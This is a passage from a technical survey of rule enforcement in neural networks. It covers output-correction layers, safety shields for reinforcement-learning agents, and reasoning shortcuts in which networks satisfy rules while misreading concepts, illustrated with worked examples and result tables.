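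*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) focuses on speed. Its layer takes one question at a time, such as "which colour is this shape?", and adjusts the probabilities just enough to put an allowed answer first. Suppose the shape must be yellow, but the network gives yellow 0.3 and the other two colours 0.5 and 0.2. The layer averages 0.3 and 0.5 to get 0.4, then sets yellow slightly above that, at 0.405, and the leading colour slightly below, at 0.395.

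When there are several questions, each answer limits which later answers are allowed. Before training, a program derives extra rules that stop an early answer from leaving a later question with no allowed answer. The time this takes can grow exponentially with the number of earlier questions linked to a single later one. The order of the questions still affects the result. If CASPER handled green first in the traffic-light example, it would keep green and turn red off.

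The main test was to find the cheapest path across a map from the game Warcraft II.

| Use of a layer | Valid path, 12×12 map (%) | Cheapest path, 12×12 (%) | Valid path, 30×30 map (%) | Cheapest path, 30×30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| CCN+ | 100 | 74.2 | Timed out | Timed out |
| CASPER, in training only | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| CASPER, after training only | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
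| CASPER, in training and afterwards | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |

Almost all of the gain came from correcting the finished network's predictions. On the larger map, the layer made every path valid, but only about one in eight had the lowest total weight. Konathala and colleagues left out systems in which the network estimates the weight of each square and an ordinary shortest-path program finds the route, because these address a different version of the task. Someone who only needs a good route would probably prefer such a system, since it also returns a valid path every time.

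A similar issue arises in their Sudoku test. With the layer, a neural solver completed 66.0 per cent of boards correctly, compared with 25.2 per cent for the best alternative. But the full system also discarded unreliable cells and passed the board to a conventional logic program, which narrowed the gap to 84.7 per cent versus 81.0 per cent.

### When correction lowers the error

Wang and colleagues worked out when a correction of this kind improves a network's probabilities. Their correction has a strength μ, which the system subtracts from the score of each forbidden answer. This multiplies the answer's probability by e^(−μ), and the system then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. A strength of 0 changes nothing, and an infinite strength is full conditioning. For the traffic light, μ = 1 reduces the weight of "both" from 0.48 to 0.18 before rescaling, and rescaling raises the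 probability of red alone from 0.32 to 0.46.

Let V again be the average probability that the network gives to forbidden answers, and let V_ora be the rule's noise rate, which is how often the true answers break the rule. Wang and colleagues prove that some positive μ lowers the average cross-entropy if and only if V is greater than V_ora.

The reason is visible in a single example. If the network gives forbidden answers a total probability v, the correction lowers the cross-entropy by

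−ln(1 − v(1 − e^(−μ))) − μ × (1 if the correct answer is forbidden, otherwise 0)

The first term is the benefit of moving probability away from forbidden answers. The second is the penalty when one of those answers is right. For a very small μ, the average benefit is about μV and the average penalty is μV_ora. As μ grows, each further increase brings less benefit but adds the same penalty, so if a very small correction doesn't help, a larger one won't either.

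Since −ln(1 − t) is at least t, the average reduction in cross-entropy is at least

V(1 − e^(−μ)) − μV_ora

Suppose the network gives forbidden answers an average probability of 0.10, and 2 per cent of correct answers break the rule.

| Strength μ | 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed reduction in cross-entropy | 0.029 | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.035 | −0.001 |

The guaranteed reduction peaks at about 0.048 near μ = 1.6, where e^(−μ) equals V_ora/V, and is slightly negative by μ = 5. The real reduction may be larger, because the formula is a lower bound. A user can estimate V from unlabelled examples and V_ora from labelled ones to check whether correction is worthwhile before using it. If a network's probabilities match the true frequencies exactly, V equals V_ora and correction cannot help.

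With a noise-free rule, the penalty disappears and full enforcement is best. Cross-entropy then falls by the average semantic loss. In the traffic-light example with a red light, it falls from 1.14 (−ln 0.32) to 0.49 (−ln 0.62). The difference of 0.65 is the semantic loss of the original output.

A rule loss therefore penalises violations, while correcting them improves the output. When the layer is present in training, it removes violations before the loss is calculated, so the loss does not discourage the network underneath from breaking the rule. This fits the CASPER result, in which a network trained with the layer but used without it produced valid paths on only 60.5 per cent of the small maps.

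Wang and colleagues also show that the network that works best with a layer may not be the one that works best alone. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, training with the layer in place is at least as good as adding it later. The advantage was tiny for the Warcraft paths and larger for gene functions, where it depended on the modified loss. Unlike a rule loss, correction does not change the Rademacher complexity, so it does not reduce the number of labelled examples needed in theory.

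### Rules that are sometimes wrong

Fully enforcing a rule that is sometimes wrong makes some correct answers impossible. PiShield's example file for traffic lights forbids red and yellow together, but British lights show both just before they turn green. A network with that rule built in could never describe this signal correctly, even with clear images and many training examples.

If some correct answers break the rule, the damage from enforcing it depends on the metric. Cross-entropy becomes infinite if even one correct answer gets a probability of zero. Accuracy is only capped, at 98 per cent if 2 per cent of correct answers break the rule. A network with 90 per cent accuracy could therefore still improve under full enforcement, if the layer corrects more mistakes than it causes. Getting the exceptions wrong may be acceptable when sorting photographs, but not when the exceptions are the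 dangerous cases.

A moderate μ allows exceptions to the rule. At μ = 1.6, a forbidden answer keeps about a fifth of its weight. If the network gives that answer a probability of 0.9, the corrected probability is still about 0.64, so a confident prediction can override the rule. The rule is then a soft constraint, since no setting of μ can both allow genuine exceptions and guarantee that the output never breaks the rule.

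### Correction after training with a heavy rule weight

A designer might hope to combine the two approaches by training with a high rule weight λ and then correcting whatever violations remain. With a noisy rule, the training can leave the correction nothing to gain. Wang and colleagues prove that this happens whenever

λ ≥ 1 / (V_ora − lowest achievable violation)

provided that the noise rate is above the lowest achievable violation. The rule loss here is the forbidden probability itself. If 5 per cent of correct answers break the rule and some available network has no violations, the limit is 1/0.05, so correction cannot help from λ = 20 onwards. If the lowest achievable violation is 1 per cent, the limit rises to 25.

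The result follows from the limit on violations after training, which is 1/λ plus the lowest achievable violation. At λ = 20, the network gives forbidden answers an average probability of at most 0.05, which is no more than the share of true answers that the rule forbids. If training has pushed this probability below 0.05, any correction raises the cross-entropy, and moving some probability back to the forbidden answers would improve the network.

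Wang and colleagues show that training with both correction and a rule loss can achieve a lower cross-entropy than the best uncorrected network, as long as correction helps that network and the rule loss's weight, λ, is small enough. With a noise-free rule and full enforcement, any λ is small enough, because the correction layer reduces every network's violations to zero and the rule loss therefore has no effect.

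## Rules that restrict an agent's actions

An agent's action affects which situation it faces next, whereas correcting a prediction about one image doesn't change the next image. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy, which is the probability of taking each action in each situation. The goal is to maximize the return, the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less.

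A rule that checks each action separately can still allow a sequence of actions that leads to danger. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, give the example of a car that accelerates towards a green light. Accelerating breaks no rule at that moment, but if the light turns red, the car may be too close to stop. The experiments below put agents in simulated worlds where such mistakes have consequences, whereas the 2018 driving study scored predictions on recorded data.

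### Planning ahead with a hard shield

The original shield of Alshiekh and colleagues avoids this problem by treating control as a game between the agent and its environment. At each step, the environment does anything that a simplified model allows, and then the agent chooses an action. Before training, a program finds every state from which the agent can keep to the rule forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions certain to lead to another such state.

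One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but 6 litres could flow in before it can close. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. When the tank runs low, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain out before the valve can reopen.

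Shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones in all four of the paper's test settings. With a shield, a simulated car learned more quickly to drive round a block and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the score. In a small grid world, an unshielded agent given large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the highest reward.

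When the shield replaces an action, the agent can assign the action it originally chose either a penalty or the reward that followed. In a larger grid world, the only agent to find the shortest path trained without penalties and gave the shield a ranking of three actions instead of a single choice. Under both schemes, the agent may still choose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay on.

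### Accepting a small risk

A hard shield blocks every action that could lead to an unsafe state, however unlikely, and in an unpredictable environment that may be most actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) instead compares each action's risk with that of the safest action available. An action's risk is the probability of eventually reaching an unsafe state after taking it, if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows an action if δ times its risk is no more than the lowest risk. If δ is 0.5 and the safest action carries a 1 per cent risk, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 2 per cent.

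In Pac-Man and a simulated warehouse, shielded agents performed better than unshielded ones, committed fewer violations, and needed far fewer training episodes. However, Jansen and colleagues warn that a strict shield can limit exploration and leave the agent with a poor policy.

Small risks also add up. Suppose the shield allows an action with a 2 per cent risk of disaster. About 1 per cent is immediate, and the other 1 per cent remains even if the agent takes the safest path afterwards. If the agent keeps choosing such actions, the chance of disaster within 50 choices is about 40 per cent, although the shield allows each one.

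Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both guarantee an overall risk limit and leave every safe policy alone. In their argument, a coin toss sends an agent to one of two junctions, each with a safe turn and a turn that always ends in a crash, and the overall risk of a crash must not exceed 50 per cent. An agent that takes the dangerous turn only at the left junction meets the limit, as does one that takes it only at the right. A shield that leaves both agents alone must allow the dangerous turn at both junctions, so it also allows an agent that takes it at both and always crashes. The shield cannot distinguish between these agents because its only information is which junction the agent reached.

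Heck and colleagues build shields that use records of what agents have done to gradually allow more behaviour while keeping the safety guarantee. These shields allowed much more behaviour than other safe shields but could require many records.

Limits on each action can still work well in practice. Pranger and Könighofer trained an agent to cross slippery ground beside lava, using a shield with risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The agent earned high rewards early and rarely fell in at either threshold. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

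### Probabilistic logic shields

Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, adjust the probabilities of actions instead of blocking some of them. The shield multiplies each action's probability by the probability that the action is safe, then rescales the results to sum to 1:

new probability of a = P(a) × P(safe | a) / Σ P(b) × P(safe | b), summed over all actions b

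| Action | Network's probability | Probability of being safe | Product | Probability after the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Turn | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Accelerate | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.62, the probability that the original policy acts safely. The adjustment raises this probability to 0.78. Yang and colleagues prove that the adjustment never makes a policy less safe, judged by the shield's own safety probabilities. It leaves the policy unchanged if all actions are equally dangerous, and it rules out an action completely only if that action's probability of being safe is zero.

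A short logic program calculates the safety probabilities. In one example, sensors indicate an 80 per cent chance of an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a 90 per cent chance of a crash if the car accelerates towards one. The probability that accelerating is safe is therefore 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. The program needs rules about danger but not a full model of the surroundings.

### Learning through the shield

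Many shields reject unsafe actions and make the agent choose again until it picks a safe one. If training doesn't account for the rejections, it treats the accepted action as if the network had chosen it without the shield.

If such a shield always rejects "accelerate" in the example above, the car brakes 62.5 per cent of the time and turns 37.5 per cent, although the network's own probabilities are 50 and 30 per cent. If braking earns a reward of 1 and turning earns 1.05, training should shift towards turning. On average, an update based on the real frequencies lowers the network's score for braking by 0.012 and raises its score for turning by the same amount. An update based on the network's own probabilities raises the score for braking by 0.116 on average and the score for turning by only 0.088, which makes braking more likely relative to turning even though it earns less. Subtracting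 the average reward first, as many programs do, would fix this simple case, but only if the estimate of that average is accurate.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the part of the agent that estimates future reward should learn from the action carried out. Yang and colleagues also train the network through the shield. The shield's multiplying and rescaling are smooth operations, so the computer can calculate how each of the network's weights affects the final probabilities. They prove that this method converges to an optimal policy if the safety information is perfect, but the theorem they rely on normally guarantees only a local optimum for neural networks.

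A probabilistic shield makes dangerous actions less likely at each step, but a network can still outweigh it by strongly favoring one. If the network gives 0.99 to an action that is safe with probability 0.1, and 0.01 to one that is safe with probability 0.9, the dangerous action keeps a probability of 0.92 after the shield. Training will encourage this if the dangerous action earns a high reward. Yang and colleagues therefore add a semantic loss, λ × −ln P(safe), calculated from the shielded policy, to discourage the network from favoring dangerous actions. In the three-action example, P(safe) is 0.78, so −ln P(safe) is about 0.25.

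### Reward and violations in three games

Yang and colleagues tested the method on three games, each in two versions. In Stars, the agent collects stars while avoiding fixed fires. In Pacman, the fires move, and in Car Racing, the agent must drive round a track without touching the grass. They compared the method with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and with PPO behind a rejecting shield called VSRL. The table shows the return late in training, then the total violations since the start, both rescaled for each game. The sensors were slightly noisy, and the figures are averages of five runs.

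| Game | No shield | Rejecting shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1 | 0.68 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.00 | 0.74 / 0.01 |
| Stars 2 | 0.50 / 0.89 | 0.43 / 0.59 | 0.46 / 0.35 |
| Pacman 1 | 0.74 / 0.92 | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| Pacman 2 | 0.56 / 0.82 | 0.46 / 0.67 | 0.62 / 0.59 |
| Car Racing 1 | 0.77 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.18 |
| Car Racing 2 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.51 | 0.74 / 0.17 |

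The probabilistic shield reduced violations in all six games. It raised the return in four and lowered it slightly in the other two, Stars 2 and Pacman 1. The comparison somewhat favours the shield, because the researchers chose λ separately for each game to minimise violations, and the agent without a shield had no safety sensors.

They also tried five values of λ:

| Game and measure | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
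|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars 1, return | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Stars 1, violations | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Stars 2, return | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Stars 2, violations | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Pacman 1, return | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Pacman 1, violations | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Pacman 2, return | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
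| Pacman 2, violations | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Car Racing 1, return | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Car Racing 1, violations | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Car Racing 2, return | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| Car Racing 2, violations | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.77 |

Raising λ from 0 to 0.1 improved both safety and return in Stars 2 and both versions of Car Racing. In Stars 1, it improved safety but lowered the return. In Pacman, the safety term never reduced violations, and it lowered the return at most settings.

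At λ = 5, every game had its lowest return and more violations than at λ = 1. Five of the six games also had more violations than with no safety term. Excessive caution would lower the return but not raise violations, so the agents had probably learned neither the game nor the rule. In the 2018 driving study, danger also rose at a very high λ.

A further test tried the safety loss and the shielded updates separately. Averaged over the six games with noisy sensors, violations were 0.55 with only the loss, 0.49 with only the shielded updates and 0.33 with both. The loss alone did better than the shield alone in Car Racing, where the sensors detect nearby grass but not the car's momentum. Momentum also explains why the rejecting shield caused more violations in that game than having no shield, even with perfect sensors.

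### When the sensors or the model are wrong

A rejecting shield needs yes-or-no readings, so it rounds a 40 per cent chance of fire down to "no fire". A probabilistic shield can use the 40 per cent directly. Yang and colleagues argue that this makes it safer when sensors are noisy, but their results barely support this. With noisy sensors, the average violation figure was 0.33 for the probabilistic shield and 0.55 for the rejecting one. With perfect sensors the gap was about the same (0.34 against 0.58). The noisy sensors were also more than 99 per cent accurate, so the test gives little evidence of how well either shield would work with poor ones.

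In the more cautious approach of *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025), the perception system reports a set of plausible states, and the shield allows only actions that are safe in all of them. If a traffic light could be red or green, the car has to stop. This kind of safety guarantee depends on knowing how often perception fails, and *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) points out that the conditions an agent meets never exactly match the data used to estimate that failure rate.

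Errors in the model of the agent's surroundings have a similar effect. In experiments in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), shields that relied on a single estimate of each learned probability could violate the safety requirement. The paper's proposed shield instead allows for a range of values for each probability, and it blocks fewer actions as the estimates improve.

### Shielding several steps at once

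A probabilistic logic shield can look further ahead if its program describes future steps, but the computation required grows steeply. In Pacman, looking two steps ahead instead of one cut violations from 0.82 to 0.65 and raised the return from 0.81 to 0.85. With three steps, violations fell to 0.57 and the return rose to 0.86. At four steps, the circuit that calculates the probabilities was 45 times larger than at three, and one evaluation took 27 seconds, so Yang and colleagues reported no training result.

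Ascari and colleagues apply the shield to options, which are courses of action lasting several steps, such as "drive to the next junction on the left". An option's safety is the product of its steps' safety probabilities, averaged over the ways the option might unfold. Twenty steps that are each 99 per cent safe make an option about 82 per cent safe.

Calculating the safety of a whole option directly would require a model of the agent's surroundings, so a second network, the safety critic, learns to estimate it from experience. After each step, the critic's training target is the safety of that step multiplied by its current estimate for the rest of the option. If the step is 0.9 safe and the estimate for the rest is 0.8, the target is 0.72. The shield then uses these estimates to reweight options in the same way as it reweights single actions.

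The method was tested in LogiCity, a simulated city where an agent earns a reward only by reaching its goal. In half the episodes, pedestrians block the shortest route. The larger map also has a forbidden military zone, which makes the safe detour long. On the smaller map, the agent is forced to repeat its last move 30 per cent of the time, so it can't always stop in time.

On the smaller map, nearly all methods found a good route. The option shield led to 75 per cent fewer violations than a one-step shield when the critic learned during training, and 98 per cent fewer when the critic had learned beforehand. The second figure may overstate the method's benefit, because the critic needs earlier experience that could involve violations.

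On the larger map, the agent with an option shield learned the task with 87 per cent fewer violations than the same agent without a shield. The agent with a one-step shield never learned to reach the goal, but the shield may not be the cause, because an unshielded agent choosing single steps also failed.

Penalties for violations made agents too cautious on this map. The reward for reaching the goal was 1, and a penalty of only 0.1 was enough to stop the agent from ever learning to reach it. Five larger penalties had the same result. The researchers also tried a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while violations exceed a limit. With the limit set to zero, the outcome depended on how fast the weight could rise:

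| Step size of the multiplier | Return | Total violations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.607 | 817 |
| 0.02 | 0.405 | 638 |
| 0.05 | 0.203 | 370 |
| 0.15 | 0.000 | 206 |

These agents gave up the task as they became safer, but agents with the option shield could be safe without giving it up. However, the shield had some advantages in the test, because the researchers supplied suitable options, the safety rules were correct and the sensors had no noise. The researchers have not yet tried the method in a realistic driving simulator.

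### Several agents

Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave shields to agents that learn alongside one another. Most of their rules promote cooperation, so "safety" in these tests means following the rule. In Stag-Hunt, two agents earn a large reward by hunting a stag together, but an agent that hunts it alone pays a penalty. Hunting a hare brings a small, certain reward. Without shields, the agents settled on hares and earned about 2 per round. With a shield that forbids hunting hares, they earned 5, but they had only one action left and so nothing to learn.

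A grid version, with plants instead of hares, is more informative. A weak shield lets an agent hunt only when both agents are next to the stag. A strong shield also makes each agent move towards the stag and wait there for its partner.

| Average per episode | Plants | Stags | Failed solo hunts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 13.7 |
| Weak shield | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 68.5 |
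| Strong shield | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 386.9 |

The strong shield raised the reward 28-fold because its rules describe most of a winning strategy, but failed solo hunts, the risky event in this game, doubled. Agents followed the weak rules 96 per cent of the time and the strong rules 95 per cent, so the two shields could not be ranked by compliance alone.

Among five agents, cooperation increased as more of them had shields. The effect was strongest when all five used the same network, because what the shielded agents learned also changed how the others behaved. But shields that forced agents to cooperate lowered their average reward in a game where cooperating means paying into a shared pot that loses half its value on average.

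Chatterji and Acar also tested a single agent that had to balance a pole on a cart while staying near the centre of a track. With a shield, the agent followed the rule almost perfectly within 10 training episodes. Without one, its final score for following the rule was about 0.88. Values of λ from 0.5 to 2 made no clear difference. The unshielded agent earned more reward, although its results varied more and training had not finished after 500 episodes. With DQN, a different learning algorithm, the rule was applied only through the loss and had no significant effect on safety, which was already above 0.9 in most runs.

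Giving each agent its own shield keeps the amount of computation proportional to the number of agents, but the logic takes a lot of computation to evaluate as the number of states and actions grows. Someone also has to write the rules by hand, and Chatterji and Acar caution that this can introduce biases and leave gaps.

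## Outputs that satisfy the rule with the wrong concepts

Shields and output layers apply their rules to the labels a network outputs, such as "red light" or "pedestrian". If the network outputs "red light" whenever a pedestrian is present, the system can satisfy every rule and still be dangerous.

In many systems that use rules, such as the digit adders described earlier, a network recognises concepts and a program calculates the answer from them. Training usually checks only the answer, because labelling every concept is expensive. A low violation rate can then hide two failures. The network may satisfy "if P, then Q" by never predicting P, or it may give concepts the wrong meaning while still getting every answer right.

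### Satisfying "if P, then Q" without P

Some of the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier satisfied a rule about cats by never predicting "cat", which was noticeable from their low accuracy. The failure is easier to miss when it affects a single class that has no labels. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* tests this by removing the label from every 6 in MNIST and adding the rule "if the image turned upside down is a 9, the image is a 6". A network that recognises 9s could use this rule to learn what a 6 looks like.

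| Training | All digits, correct (%) | 6s, rule holds (%) | 6s, upside-down image not read as 9 (%) | 6s, read as 6 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 89.4 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 85.5 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |
| DL2 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 0.0 |
| New loss | 98.8 | 98.9 | 49.7 | 97.7 |

With DL2, the rule held for 91.3 per cent of the 6s, but the network never classified one as a 6. It had learned not to classify an upside-down 6 as a 9.

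No labelled image shows a 6, so ordinary training pushes the probability of "6" towards 0 for all images. Suppose the network gives the upside-down image a probability of 0.7 for "9" and the original a probability of 0.01 for "6". Semantic loss then lowers the score for "9" with a slope of 0.68 and raises the score for "6" with a slope of 0.02. A larger λ multiplies both slopes by the same factor, so the push towards the wrong solution, lowering "9", stays about 30 times stronger than the push to raise "6".

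The new loss treats the rule as "the upside-down image is not a 9, or the image is a 6" and gives each part a weight:

rule loss = τ × loss of "not a 9" + (1 − τ) × loss of "a 6"

Training adjusts both the network and τ, which lies between 0 and 1. For real 6s, the weight gradually moved to "the image is a 6". The method needs no labelled 6s, but it needs unlabelled 6s, labels for the other digits, and a rule whose "if" part the network can learn to recognise from those labels.

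The loss also helped in a test without a missing class, predicting the shortest distances between points in a graph. The rules required that distances be the same in both directions and that no detour be shorter than the direct distance. DL2 raised the mean squared error from 8.90 to 14.21, while the new loss lowered it to 7.09.

However, the formula does not favour the intended part of the rule. Once τ settles, the loss equals the smaller of the two losses, so the weight can also move to "not a 9" if that part becomes easier first. This may be why Takemura and Inoue (2026) did not reproduce the result in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, where they repeated the test with 10,000 training samples and five passes through them. In their version, the method satisfied the rule by avoiding "9" and recognised none of the 6s.

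### Right sums from misread digits

A network can also report every concept the rules mention and give accurate answers that comply with the rules, yet misidentify the concepts. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) call this a reasoning shortcut in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*.

Their simplest case has two training examples. One shows a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and the other shows a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. The rule is that the answer must equal the sum of the digits. A network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. It would calculate 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, so both answers are right and the rule holds. But for a new pair, a 2 and a 4, it would answer 7 instead of 6.

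Many other misreadings work too. If the network reads each image separately, there are ten ways to choose two digits that add up to 9 and six ways to choose two that add up to 5, which makes 60 combinations. Only one of them is correct. More labels reduce the number:

| What the labels show | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| Sum | 60 |
| Sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| Sum and product | 4 |
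| Sum, product, and whether the first digit is larger | 1 |

A network that swaps 4 and 5 still gets the sum 9 and the product 20, so Marconato and colleagues are mistaken when they write that the sum and product together leave only the correct reading. Addition and multiplication ignore the order of the digits, so the labels need to include something that depends on it, such as which digit is larger. Adding the training pairs 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 would also work, because the network must read 5 as 5 to get the first sum right, and the other digits follow.

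### When red lights and pedestrians both mean "stop"

The driving example uses the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and otherwise go". A network that labels pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians makes the right decision in every scene. More data doesn't help, even if it includes every combination of pedestrians and lights, because the two concepts have the same effect on the decision.

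Confusing two concepts becomes dangerous when a new rule treats them differently. Suppose engineers put the same network in an ambulance and add an exception that lets the vehicle go in an emergency if there is no pedestrian on the road.

| Scene | What the network reports | Decision under the old rule | Decision in an emergency | Correct decision in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, no red light | Red light, no pedestrian | Stop | Go | Stop |
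| Red light, no pedestrian | Pedestrian, no red light | Stop | Stop | Go |
| Both | Both | Stop | Stop | Stop |

In the first scene, the ambulance drives at the pedestrian. The program applied the new rule correctly, so counting rule violations from the network's reports would not reveal the error.

Marconato and colleagues note that shortcuts do no harm if users need only accurate, rule-abiding answers in the conditions of training. They become a problem when someone relies on the concepts themselves. A shield that reads the "pedestrian" output would guard against the wrong thing. A formal proof that the car stops whenever "pedestrian" is true would not show that it stops for real pedestrians. The system's explanations would also mislead an investigator, because they would give a red light as the reason for a stop that a pedestrian caused.

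### What makes a shortcut possible

Let g be the true concepts in a scene, β(g) the answer that the rules give for them, and α a way of misreading concepts. A misreading goes unnoticed if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

The number of shortcuts is the number of such α minus one, for the correct mapping. In the driving example, three combinations of the two concepts mean "stop" and one means "go". A network can map each "stop" combination to any of the three, which gives 3³ = 27 mappings and therefore 26 shortcuts.

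The number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the training data, the loss and the network. There are more shortcuts when many combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, and when the training data cover fewer combinations. The loss can include terms that penalise some misreadings. For example, a term that requires the system to redraw the images from the concepts would penalise a network that reads both 2 and 5 as 4, but not one that gives each digit a different wrong name.

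A less flexible network can represent fewer misreadings. In the earlier test, whose labels show only whether two binary digits differ, a network that reads both images together has 15 possible shortcuts, while one that applies the same reader to each image separately has only one, which swaps 0 and 1. If the task is addition and the training data include every pair of digits, a network that reads each image separately with the same reader has no shortcuts, because c + c is different for every digit c. This is harder to apply to driving, because the system must first find which part of the picture contains which object.

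### Symmetries in the rules

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, trace shortcuts to symmetries, or ways of exchanging concepts that keep every rule true. In one of their examples, four kinds of image represent 0, 1, 2 and 3. The only rules are that the digits assigned to the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do those assigned to the images of 1 and 2. Even if each kind of image must get a different digit, eight assignments satisfy the rules, including one that swaps 1 and 2.

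This suggests testing for shortcuts by swapping each pair of concepts and checking whether the rules still hold. If they do, there is a shortcut. But there can be a shortcut even when every swap breaks a rule. Suppose three kinds of image represent 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each is one more than the last, counting in a circle so that 0 follows 2. Every swap breaks a rule, but the network can still satisfy them all by reading the images as 1, 2, 0 or as 2, 0, 1.

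The type of symmetry determines how many labels are needed. In the circular example, labeling one kind of image is enough to determine the other two. In the four-digit example, no rule links the two pairs, so each pair needs its own label.

Takemura and colleagues wrote a program that searches for alternative readings before training. No known algorithm is fast for every set of rules, but their program took less than a second on each of eight benchmarks. On BDD-OIA, a driving benchmark with 21 concepts, it found at least 10,000 alternative readings, and its repair procedure had to fix the meaning of all 21 concepts to remove them. The researchers used only a handful of made-up scenes for the driving benchmarks, so real training data might exclude many of these readings.

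### Why a larger λ cannot help

A network with a perfect reasoning shortcut has zero task loss and zero rule loss, just like a network that identifies the concepts correctly, so their total losses are equal at every λ. Making the rule a hard constraint doesn't help either, because the shortcut already satisfies it. If the loss includes a term for a few labelled concepts, raising λ could make the problem worse by reducing that term's relative weight.

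### Finding a shortcut after training

The most direct way to check for wrong concepts is to label the concepts in some test images and compare the labels with the network's predictions. One common measure, concept collapse, is the share of concepts that the network never predicts. It detects a network that labels several digits as 4, but not one that swaps 0 and 1.

Without concept labels, developers can train several networks (five to ten are usually enough) and compare the concepts they predict. If networks with perfect answers predict different concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Matching predictions don't rule out a shortcut, because all the networks may have learned the same one. Marconato and colleagues describe a method, BEARS, that makes differences more likely by rewarding them during training. In the driving example, the networks' averaged predictions would be uncertain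 about pedestrians and red lights but confident about green lights. This shows developers which concepts to label first, but it doesn't remove the shortcut.

### One labelled example per concept

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a few labelled examples to fix what each concept means. Their network turns every image into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. The prototype of a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The closer a new image is to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes:

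P(c) = exp(−d²(c)) / Σ exp(−d²(k)), summed over all concepts k

Here d(c) is the distance to the prototype of c. If the squared distances to two prototypes are 1 and 3, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. When the rule loss corrects the prediction for an unlabelled image, the correction depends on these distances as well as on the rule, so the image tends to keep the same concept as the labelled examples it resembles.

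The table shows the effect on DeepProbLog, one of the two-stage systems. The F1 score is 1 if the network finds every instance of each concept and reports no false ones.

| Concept F1 score | MNIST-EvenOdd | Kand-Logic | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and answer labels only | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| With pretraining on labelled concepts | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| With prototypes | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

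MNIST-EvenOdd is an addition task with only a few pairs of digits. With prototypes, one labelled image of each digit was enough to raise the score from 0.04 to 0.96. Pretraining did much worse, although it also used more than 150 altered copies of the labelled images. On Kand-Logic, a task about patterns of coloured shapes, pretraining did almost as well as prototypes, so most of the gain there came from having labels rather than from using prototypes.

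The method helped much less on real driving scenes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled all 21 concepts in 126 images, but the score rose only from 0.08 to 0.16, with a spread of about 0.15 between runs. Concept collapse fell from 0.82 to 0.35, so the network used more of the concepts, but it still got most of them wrong.

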